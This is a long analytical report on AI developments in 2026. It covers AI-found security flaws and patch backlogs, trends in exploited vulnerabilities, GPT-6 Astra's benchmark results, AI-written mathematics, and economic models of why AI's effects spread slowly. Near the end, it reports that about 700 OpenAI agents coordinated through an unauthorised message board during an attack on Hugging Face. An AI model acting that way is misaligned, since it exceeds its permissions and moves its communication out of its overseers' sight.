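The extra work has affected companies and public agencies even when nothing breaks. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Mythos had found. According to NDTV, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set aside about 29,000 older flaws in April and no longer gives them a full analysis. In June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) dropped its fixed deadlines for repairs. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that the agency now tells organisations to start with flaws that attackers are already using and with machines reachable from the internet.

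### Finding sped up faster than fixing

AI can search thousands of programs for security flaws at once, but a person usually has to confirm that each flaw is real, tell the maintainers, and check that the fix does no harm. By late May, Anthropic had found an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in open-source projects. It had reported 530 of them to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Serious flaws took about two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

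The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public record of 2 November, which listed 37,966 findings, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck could trace 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total.

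These figures understate what Glasswing has achieved. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the public record covers only open-source software, so it omits the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. VulnCheck's own count is also twice the number of fixes in the record, which suggests that Anthropic is slow to update it. Anthropic still has a backlog, however. In October, it said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

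Anthropic has since offered maintainers unchecked reports, which the maintainers then have to check themselves. Curl's maintainers have published 34 of these reports and assessed 25 of them, rejecting 19 and confirming six as minor flaws. Sending reports faster therefore doesn't necessarily lead to faster repairs.

AI may eventually relieve the bottleneck by writing fixes as well. In November, the maintainer of one part of the Linux kernel said it was receiving more AI-written fixes than bug reports. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, saw this as a sign that the situation might be improving, but Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026) quotes him as saying that most other parts had not reached that point.

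A patch protects only the machines that install it. In September, about 41% of web traffic from Windows computers in India came from Windows 10, which now receives security fixes only if users join an extended update programme. About one in five Android devices browsing the web in India ran version 12 or older, for which Google no longer provides critical system fixes. Devices that don't receive fixes will stay exposed however quickly AI finds and repairs flaws in newer software.

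### Attacks rose later and by less

The number of flaws that attackers use has grown much more slowly than the number that researchers disclose. CISA added 245 flaws to its list of those with confirmed attacks in all of 2025, and 283 in 2026 by early November, according to NDTV. Those figures suggest a modest increase, but the 2026 count is incomplete.

A newer count, KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), found a larger change. CISA had added 324 flaws by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 it had added by the same date in 2025. KBY is a small firm that made its own count, but its monthly figures add up to 282 by the end of October, which is consistent with NDTV's number. Most of the increase came after July. CISA added 172 flaws from January to July, up from 152 in the same months of 2025, and 152 from August to 27 November, up from 72. Reports from July that attacks had not increased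 were accurate then but are now out of date.

Other organisations use different standards of evidence, so their totals differ even more than the counts of disclosures.

| Flaws that attackers used | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's list, 1 January to 27 November | 224 | 324 |
| VulnCheck's list | 884 in the full year | 1,363 by mid-November |
| Google's count, monthly average | 10.5 | 18 from January to August |
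| Google's count of zero-days, monthly average | 8 | 11 from January to August |

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a fix is available. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google counted 22 in August. The average for the eight months implies that the first seven had about nine each, so August alone accounts for more than half of the increase over 2025. Google warns that a single group's campaign can shift such small numbers. August could be the start of a new level or an exception.

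The proportion of flaws that attackers use has not risen with the number of disclosures. VulnCheck puts it at a stable 1.4%, while Google's figure for flaws disclosed in 2026 is 0.23%. VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws attributed to AI in the first half of the year, or 1.3%, much the same as for other flaws. Because the total is growing, a stable share still means more attacks, and defenders have far more reports to sort through to find the few that matter.

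Restricted access probably explains part of the delay. Only about 50 organisations could use Mythos at first, and Anthropic added roughly 150 in June. Anthropic warned then that competitors might have comparable models within six to 12 months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. In September, OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk. Defenders therefore had a head start of several months, which they used to fix many flaws before attackers knew about them.

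The repairs may have contributed to the later rise. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and anyone who has not installed it remains vulnerable. Google's researchers suspect that most of the growth in attacks comes from flaws that were already public, and that AI may be helping attackers exploit them sooner. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in remote-access software, for example, and one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups were doing so within a week, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). In VulnCheck's data, the median time from disclosure to first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

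In November, Google reported what it called the first observed attack in which an AI system found and exploited flaws without human intervention. According to Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026), Google found that the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Investigators often discover attacks months after they happen, so the counts for late 2026 will probably rise.

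## Can one system cross several thresholds at once?

Claude Mythos Preview was far ahead of trend in one field. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026, made very large gains in several fields at once, including abstract games, mathematics and computer security. Its score on the general ECI, however, was roughly on trend. A release can stay on the general trend and still make large gains in several fields because it improves many related abilities together, and so crosses thresholds of similar difficulty at the same time.

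### Where Astra gained most

OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 33 tests of ability. Astra scored higher on all 33, by more than 20 points on ten and by less than three on eleven.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Unfamiliar games without instructions | 7.8% | 62.7% |
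| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific work through typed commands | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| ExploitBench, June to August 2026 | Exploits for recent software flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics problems | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work in many steps | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

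In ARC-AGI-3, players have to work out each game's rules and goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software for managing the model's memory.

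People can solve all the games. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as its human baseline. With OpenAI's memory software, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. That puts it ahead of the typical successful player, who had no special skill at puzzles, but nobody knows how it compares with the best players. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even after it could solve the games.

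Progress on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of problems with known answers, was less sudden and was spread over a year and several releases. The best model scored about 5% in July 2025. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 87.8% on a corrected set, and Astra later scored 97.6% on that set, solving only about four more problems.

Astra was also the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber security, the top level in its safety policy. This rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own model. On the main version of ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits, Astra scored 100%, up from Sol's 78.5%. Because old flaws may have appeared in the models' training data, OpenAI built another version from flaws of the previous three months, and success on it rose from 5.5% to 39.0%. According to expert-led assessments, Astra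 without safeguards could also break into well-protected browsers through previously unknown flaws.

### The same model with better memory

Both ARC-AGI-3 scores come from Astra, run on two different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tested Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

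| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter's best run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best standard run. Memory seems to have been the last bottleneck in these games, and removing that bottleneck raised the best score by 37 points without any change to the model.

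Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9%, achieved with an adapter, with Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, still a very large gain for models released eight weeks apart. The adapter score is more relevant for judging what Astra can do with its maker's own software. ARC Prize now publishes both Astra scores. It called Astra a "step-function change" but did not claim that it was AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real problems.

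### Where Astra gained little or fell behind

On Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert-written questions from many academic subjects, Astra scored 57.2% with tools. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released two days earlier, scored 65.0%. OpenAI gave no score for Astra's predecessor, Sol, so the result doesn't show whether Astra improved on it.

Small gains on other tests have different explanations. Sol had already scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, which left Astra little room to improve. Astra gained only 0.4 points on LifeSciBench, even though that test left plenty of room. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives Astra 164 on the software engineering version of the ECI, behind Fable 5.1's 167, but a record 170 on the mathematics version.

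Even in mathematics, Astra failed at most of the unsolved problems in one test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none.

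Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, at a total cost of over $220,000, and it settled three more. Its successes were concentrated in a few problems. It disproved one conjecture in six attempts out of six and proved another in four out of four, but made 172 attempts at the problems it never solved. Repeated attempts therefore helped much less than they would if each attempt had the same small chance of success on every problem.

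Two solutions are a more impressive result than they may seem. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known methods. Bloom chose these 68 problems so that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a leading journal. The test may also understate mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to an earlier Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to prove a result that the paper could cite.

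### An ordinary step on the general index

GPT-5 set an ECI record of 150 in August 2025, almost 13 months before Astra's release. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, the record would have reached 165.0 by Astra's release, or 166.1 at the 15 points a year in Epoch AI's earlier analysis. Epoch AI has published scores of both 166 and 167 for Astra. These are 1.0 and 2.0 points above the first projection. Against the second, the lower score is 0.1 points below and the higher is 0.9 points above.

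| Astra's score | Trend of 14 points a year | Trend of 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 166 | just under one month ahead | level |
| 167 | just under two months ahead | under one month ahead |

If scores rise 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5's record of 162.5 in June, the lead is a month at most. These leads are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Fable 5's 90% interval extends about three points in each direction, or nearly three months of progress, and Astra's is probably similar.

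Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, likewise found Astra level with Fable 5.1 on its general index, though Astra used about a third as many output tokens. Astra was 4.5 points behind on the older version of the index that OpenAI used in its announcement, and changing the mix of tests closed that gap.

A small lead can be misleading because a test can't measure further improvement once a model has saturated it by getting nearly everything right. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how much this can matter. It estimates how long a task Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, using mostly short tests, ten of which Astra had saturated. The first estimate was 150 minutes. Adding ten hypothetical tests of two to 96 hours, all of which Astra was assumed to fail, cut it to about 19 minutes, and removing the saturated tests cut it to about nine. The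 ECI includes harder tests than these, but it could also understate a large advance if the available tests are too easy.

### Why many thresholds can fall together

Abilities share a common factor if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Astra's improvement over Sol on all 33 tests fits this pattern, although OpenAI chose which tests to publish. Epoch AI's specialised indexes also fit it, if their scales are comparable. Astra's scores in mathematics and software engineering are both within four points of its general score, while the highest general score has risen by about 36 points since June 2024, so the progress these fields share is much larger than the differences between them.

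The scores could share a common factor even if models have no single general ability, because developers train each new model on more material in almost every field, which would raise all the scores together. If progress comes from general ability, a release probably also improves skills that nobody has measured, including dangerous ones, whereas training in separate fields would mainly improve the skills that developers work on. There is evidence for both. Anthropic attributes Mythos's cyber skills to general improvements, while OpenAI gave Astra targeted training for professional work.

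The number of thresholds a release crosses also depends on their spacing. In this invented example, a model scores 160 on a common scale, and its successor, released five months later, scores 166. At 14 points a year, five months of progress is 5.8 points, so the new model is almost exactly on trend.

| Field | Threshold if close together | Threshold if far apart |
|---|---|---|
| A | 161 | 161 |
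| B | 162 | 168 |
| C | 164 | 175 |
| D | 165 | 182 |
| E | 175 | 189 |
| **Number crossed by the new model** | **four** | **one** |

When the thresholds are close together, the new model passes four on the same day, and field E follows about eight months later if the trend continues. When they are far apart, the model passes only one. Someone counting crossings would call the first case a sudden leap in four fields, although the system improved by the same ordinary amount in both cases.

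A real model's level in each field also differs from its general level. If the new model were four points weaker in field D, its level there would be 162, and it would miss that threshold. Such a weakness could explain why Astra led the general index but scored below Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Thresholds in AI testing are likely to be close together. Test-makers want problems that current models can't solve but future models might, so tests from the same year tend to be similarly difficult. ARC Prize says its tests must advance along with AI, and it has built each generation to go beyond the last. Astra scored 98.5% on the first generation and 95.0% on the second, but Sol had already reached 97.5% and 92.5%.

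Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose too steeply for the spacing of thresholds to fully explain the rise. The record's log-odds rose by about 1.1 a month from March to July, and by about 1.0 a month from July to Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness. On the original ARC-AGI, a month of ordinary general progress adds only about 0.24 to the log-odds. Astra's result roughly continued the earlier pace on ARC-AGI-3, though that trend is weak because it rests on only two points. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 may rise unusually steeply with ability, as they would if a model either understands a game or doesn't. Or developers may have improved this skill much faster than AI in general.

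### The jagged profile

The common factor describes AI models better than people and AI together. Most people find ARC-AGI's visual puzzles easy and do little better than chance on GPQA, while many models have done well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. A model can therefore far outperform people in one field and trail them in another, even if its own scores rise together. Margondai and colleagues argued in July 2026 that people still had clear advantages in long tasks that demand reliability, truly new problems, knowing when they are wrong, learning from little data, and physical action.

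Their evidence that AI is weak on new problems is already out of date. They cited ARC-AGI-2, on which the leading systems scored under 5% at its launch in 2025 and were still far below people at the end of that year. Astra has since scored 95.0%, so the benchmark no longer supports their claim. The Erdős problems are better evidence of this weakness, though nearly all people would fail to solve them too.

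The gap in long tasks has been more persistent. In a simulated software company that Margondai and colleagues describe, the best agents completed about 30% of 175 tasks on their own, but those agents date from 2025 or earlier. Astra completed only 59.3% of the professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage? (2026)* examined more than 3,100 attempts by agents and found that poor planning and forgetting become the main causes of failure as tasks get longer. It concludes that better models alone are unlikely to solve this. The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support this conclusion, since better memory software raised Astra's score enormously. They also suggest that such a gap can close quickly once developers find the right fix.

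AI has also become better at recognising what it doesn't know, but from a poor starting point. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. This rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra, which also answered slightly more questions correctly.

AI lags furthest behind in physical work. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Results in simulation are better and improving fast. In November, *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence (2026)* reported a score of 0.58 out of 1 on the 50 public tasks of BEHAVIOR 2026, a test of simulated household chores, compared with 0.26 for the winner of the 2025 competition. That score came from a version tuned for specific tasks, and a single system for all the tasks scored 0.45. Chores are also easier in a simulated kitchen than in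 a real one, so an AI that beats experts at mathematics may still be unable to do housework.

### What "at once" means on release day

Developers publish a new model's test results together, so every threshold it passed during development seems to have been crossed on release day. "At once" therefore describes when outsiders learned of the crossings better than when they happened. For example, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported on ten mathematical results that Astra had produced during internal testing. OpenAI published them at the start of August, a month before the public could use the model.

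Announced discoveries also give a distorted picture of how often AI succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom draw on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who noted that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made, what these cost or how much people helped. A test like the Erdős set avoids these problems because its questions and budget are fixed beforehand and every result is reported.

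OpenAI crossed some thresholds only with its next release. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced a successor in November that scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam and 9 points higher on Terminal-Bench Science. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the successor was OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, its ability to speed up the development of new AI. The new safety rating accompanied gains of a few points, just as a small step on the common scale can cross a nearby threshold.

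### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The manuscripts include claimed solutions to famous problems, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. If each group answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9%, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

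OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. It also revised 14 others. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports.

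By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but mathematicians still have to check that the statement matches the original problem. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without Lean versions.

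The Erdős set is a useful outside check because Bloom chose its problems before OpenAI published the manuscripts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release. That is far more than Astra's two, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the 17 include solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and OpenAI's model didn't have to keep to the test's budget of $300 per problem.

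Many of the other results may take months or years to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the results. It is therefore still unclear how many problems the model has solved in the manuscripts without Lean proofs.

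## Why do effects spread slowly and unevenly?

OpenAI's model wrote its 722 mathematics manuscripts much faster than mathematicians can check them, and nobody can safely build on a result until someone has checked it. Most work combines steps that AI speeds up greatly with steps that it hardly touches, and the slow steps limit the whole. If a share s of a process becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same:

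speed-up of the whole process = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

Suppose a market report takes ten working days, eight for analysis and writing and two for interviewing customers, so s is 0.8. If AI makes the analysis and writing ten times faster, those eight days shrink to 0.8 days. The report then takes 2.8 days, and the firm works about 3.6 times as fast. If AI makes the analysis and writing a hundred times faster, the firm works about 4.8 times as fast. It can never work more than five times as fast, because the interviews still take two days.

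In this example, extending AI to more of the work helps more than making it faster. If AI also did half of the interviewing, at ten times human speed, the gain would rise from 3.6 to 5.3. If it did all of the interviewing at that speed, the gain would be ten. Effects can therefore stay modest for years and then grow sharply when AI takes over the last slow step.

### Weak links

The formula assumes that the firm can't replace interviews with more analysis. Economists call such inputs complements, and a missing or slow one is a weak link because more of the others doesn't make up for it. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models research as a large set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people. A parameter θ, which is always negative, sets how well extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Lower values mean tighter bottlenecks.

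The formula above is the extreme case of Jones's model, in which tasks can't make up for one another at all. With θ at −1, they partly can, and the gain becomes:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ √k)²

In this version, k is how much more a dollar of machine work achieves than a dollar of human work on the automated tasks. The table assumes that AI does 80% of the tasks.

| Advantage of AI on its tasks | Gain if tasks can't make up for one another | Gain if they partly can (θ = −1) |
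|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 12.8 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 25 |

Two people who agree about what AI can do may still disagree fivefold about its effect on research if they differ on how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones argues that anyone who predicts a large acceleration needs to take a position on the strength of bottlenecks, as well as on the share of tasks AI can perform and how well it performs them.

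Jones also finds that the return to better AI shrinks as AI improves. A 1% improvement in AI raises the rate of progress by 1% times the share of the research budget spent on machines. In the example with θ at −1, that share is 80% when machines and people are equally cost-effective, 56% when machines are ten times better, and 29% when they are a hundred times better. The share falls because machine work becomes so cheap that most of the money goes to people for the remaining tasks. It rises again only if AI takes on more of those tasks.

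Fields differ in how much of their work AI could take over. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports an estimate by Jones and co-authors that computer science and statistics could produce up to 15 times as much research if AI did everything that needs no physical activity. In chemistry and biology, the limit would be three or four times as much. Under the simple formula, those limits would mean that physical work makes up about 7% of research in the first two fields and 25% to 33% in the other two.

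Weak links also operate between industries. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety* describes the Baumol effect, in which spending moves towards services such as health care and education, where output depends on human time. Suppose half of all costs go on things that AI makes ten times cheaper to produce, and people still want the two halves in the same proportions. Total output can rise by about 80%. The slow half would then account for 91% of costs, and AI's half would look small because AI had made it so cheap.

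### When AI makes the slow step slower

In software, AI has sped up coding but added work to code review, in which colleagues check changes before accepting them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records of 300 million work events such as code changes and calendar entries. Coding productivity rose, but software output and employment did not change to match. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

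Suppose coding takes 60% of a team's time and review takes 40%. If coding becomes three times faster, the team works 1.67 times as fast. If reviews also take 50% longer, the team works only 1.25 times as fast. A test of coding ability would show the same threefold improvement in both cases.

### Reliability beyond a 50% success rate

Checking matters so much because AI still fails often. If a firm checks every result and has a person redo the failures, and AI's own working time is negligible:

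time with AI ÷ time without AI = checking time as a share of the job + failure rate

If a model succeeds at half its jobs and a firm's staff redo the rest, the firm saves 40% of its time when checking takes a tenth as long as doing the job, and nothing when checking takes half as long. A model's time horizon at 50% success is therefore a useful guide for work that is quick to check, such as a program with good automatic tests, but a poor one for legal opinions, where a careful check may require most of the original research.

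Skipping the checks requires much higher reliability. On the curve implied by METR's 50% and 80% time horizons, a model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% success only on tasks of about five minutes. The five-minute figure is rough because 99% is far above the success rates used to estimate the curve.

One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* reports that agents have done much better than people once expected. Many thought unreliability would rule agents out altogether, since one mistake in a long chain of steps could ruin the whole task. Agents can already be useful on long tasks, but a firm still has to decide which of their mistakes it can tolerate.

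### Liability and regulation

A firm saves money by not checking an AI's work only if the failure rate multiplied by the cost of a failure is less than the cost of a check. If a check costs $50 and an undetected error costs $10,000, the AI must fail less than once in 200 attempts. If an error costs only $200, it can fail almost a quarter of the time. Firms may therefore use a model unsupervised to write advertising slogans years before they can use the same model that way in medicine.

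Firms can't escape these costs by blaming the software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger misled by its chatbot about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Regulation adds delays that depend less on how good the model is. Regulators of medicines and aircraft want evidence before a product is used, and collecting it takes time even if the product is excellent. Some laws also allow only licensed people to make certain decisions, such as prescribing drugs. A better model may strengthen the case for changing such a law, but a legislature still has to change it.

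### What electrification required

American factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to change more than the motor. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that drove every machine through belts. Owners packed the machines close to the shafts, often on several floors, and had to run the whole system even when they needed only part of it. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, which brought modest savings.

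The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of production, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings, new layouts and engineers who understood them, and owners had little reason to scrap equipment that still worked. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and more than half by 1920. Manufacturing productivity growth rose strongly in the 1920s.

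*Faster, Please!* lists similar complementary investments for AI: data systems, redesigned processes, legal compliance and training. This spending can lower measured productivity before raising it, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year, and the firm moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. For two years, output is 90 units with the same wage bill. If the new process then yields 120 units a year, the firm recovers the lost output in the third year. Measured productivity dips because statistics include the ten employees' wages as a cost but mostly leave out the value of the new process they created.

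However, the J-curve is a weak excuse for any particular disappointing result. A firm wasting its money on AI would have the same dip, and only results from later years could show whether the investment would pay off.

AI's effects may also depend on complementary changes across the whole economy. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, told Patel in *AGI is still 30 years away* that calling AI progress an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Agriculture, transport, law, finance and cities all changed alongside the engines. Besiroglu still expects growth to accelerate greatly, so the need for such changes doesn't imply that AI's effect will be small.

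### Competence and coordination

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) of Google DeepMind give another reason why AI can outperform individual workers without changing the economy much. They argue that competition in most markets is between organisations rather than individuals. Their model separates competence, meaning skill at tasks such as coding, from coordination, the ability to work with others. In it, greater competence raises output per worker in firms of every size, while better coordination lets a firm grow larger before adding workers becomes counterproductive.

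In their example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which punishes weak links:

competence = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ coding score + 1 ÷ writing score)

A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 on both skills would be more competent than either specialist alone but less competent than the team. Imas and colleagues call the team's advantage "mosaic intelligence". Copies of one AI model lack this advantage because they share the same strengths and weaknesses.

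The best size for a firm in the example depends only on average coordination:

best number of workers = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

At a coordination score of 0.75, that of the human specialists, the best firm size is six. It rises to about 16 at 0.9 and 174 at 0.99. At 1 there is no best size, and above 1 a larger firm always produces more per worker. AI is "supercompetent" when it exceeds every human at every productive task, and "supercooperative" when its coordination score exceeds 1.

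Supercompetent AI makes production cheaper, but AI firms in the example stay at about seven copies. It also changes which human skills are scarce, so people who are good at coordinating become more valuable than specialists. If AI becomes supercooperative, a single giant AI firm takes over any market that is large enough, while human firms can survive in small ones.

Jobs can disappear gradually or suddenly in the model, depending on whether people and AI work in the same firms. In one case where they do, a firm gradually reduces its specialists from 4.58 to none as the AI's task scores rise from 3 to 3.4 (the model allows fractions of a worker). In another case, where they work in separate firms, AI firms become cheaper when AI's coordination reaches about 0.85. Every human-only firm then closes, and specialist employment falls from twelve to zero. This happens well below the coordination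 threshold of 1, so waiting for AI to become supercooperative would give no warning.

AI currently seems far from that threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the agents raises output by only 39% to 60%. They caution that these estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner. They also cite a finding that systems of several agents fail on 41% to 87% of tasks, because agents work at cross purposes, lose information or check one another's work badly. But in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 700 OpenAI agents coordinated through a message board that nobody had authorised. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown of control, though it also suggests that agents can sometimes cooperate on a large scale.

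The model fits the uneven effects seen so far. Disruption has been clearest on online freelance platforms, where people mostly work alone and coordination matters least. Imas expects AI's effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment or market structure. In the example, an AI about as good as the average individual leaves everyone employed but cuts specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90.

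The model compares the economy before and after AI improves, with firms already reorganised, so it can't show how many years reorganisation takes. The paper presents its results as scenarios rather than forecasts. The model also focuses on how well AI agents work in teams, but AI could help people coordinate too. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models AI that lowers coordination costs inside firms, and points to evidence that firms adopting AI are removing layers of management.

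### Is general AI a milestone?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that reaching AGI would not be a milestone. They contrast it with the first nuclear weapon, which was impossible to miss and had immediate consequences. They think no single level of AI ability has the same significance, and that if a company announced it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have nothing to act on.

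Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of an improved version of OpenAI's o3 that always finds the right web page and can download and run code when a task requires it. It would beat people at many tasks, including chess, since it could download a chess program. That would meet some definitions of AGI. But it couldn't learn a new skill from experience without further training, and it would probably fail at many real jobs. People would have to build products around it, train workers, reorganise firms and settle the rules. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity and computers, and people to move to tasks that AI has not yet taken over.

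They also distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power to change the world, which depends on its access and authority. On this view, better AI need not bring a point at which people lose control, because people can limit that access and authority.

The main counterargument is that AI should spread faster than electricity did. To use electricity, a factory owner had to buy motors and put up a building, while an AI supplier can deliver a new model to millions of existing customers overnight. AI can also help firms adopt it by writing the software that connects it to their records, or by training their staff. Chatbots have already spread unusually fast, with ChatGPT reaching an estimated 100 million users about two months after launch.

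Other economists take the possibility of a fast change seriously. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, predicts that social change will come "slowly at first but then suddenly". In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including Daron Acemoglu and Paul Krugman, signed a statement that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. The statement is conditional throughout and gives no timeline, as The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn…* points out. It is therefore much stronger evidence that experts think a fast change is possible than that they think it is likely.

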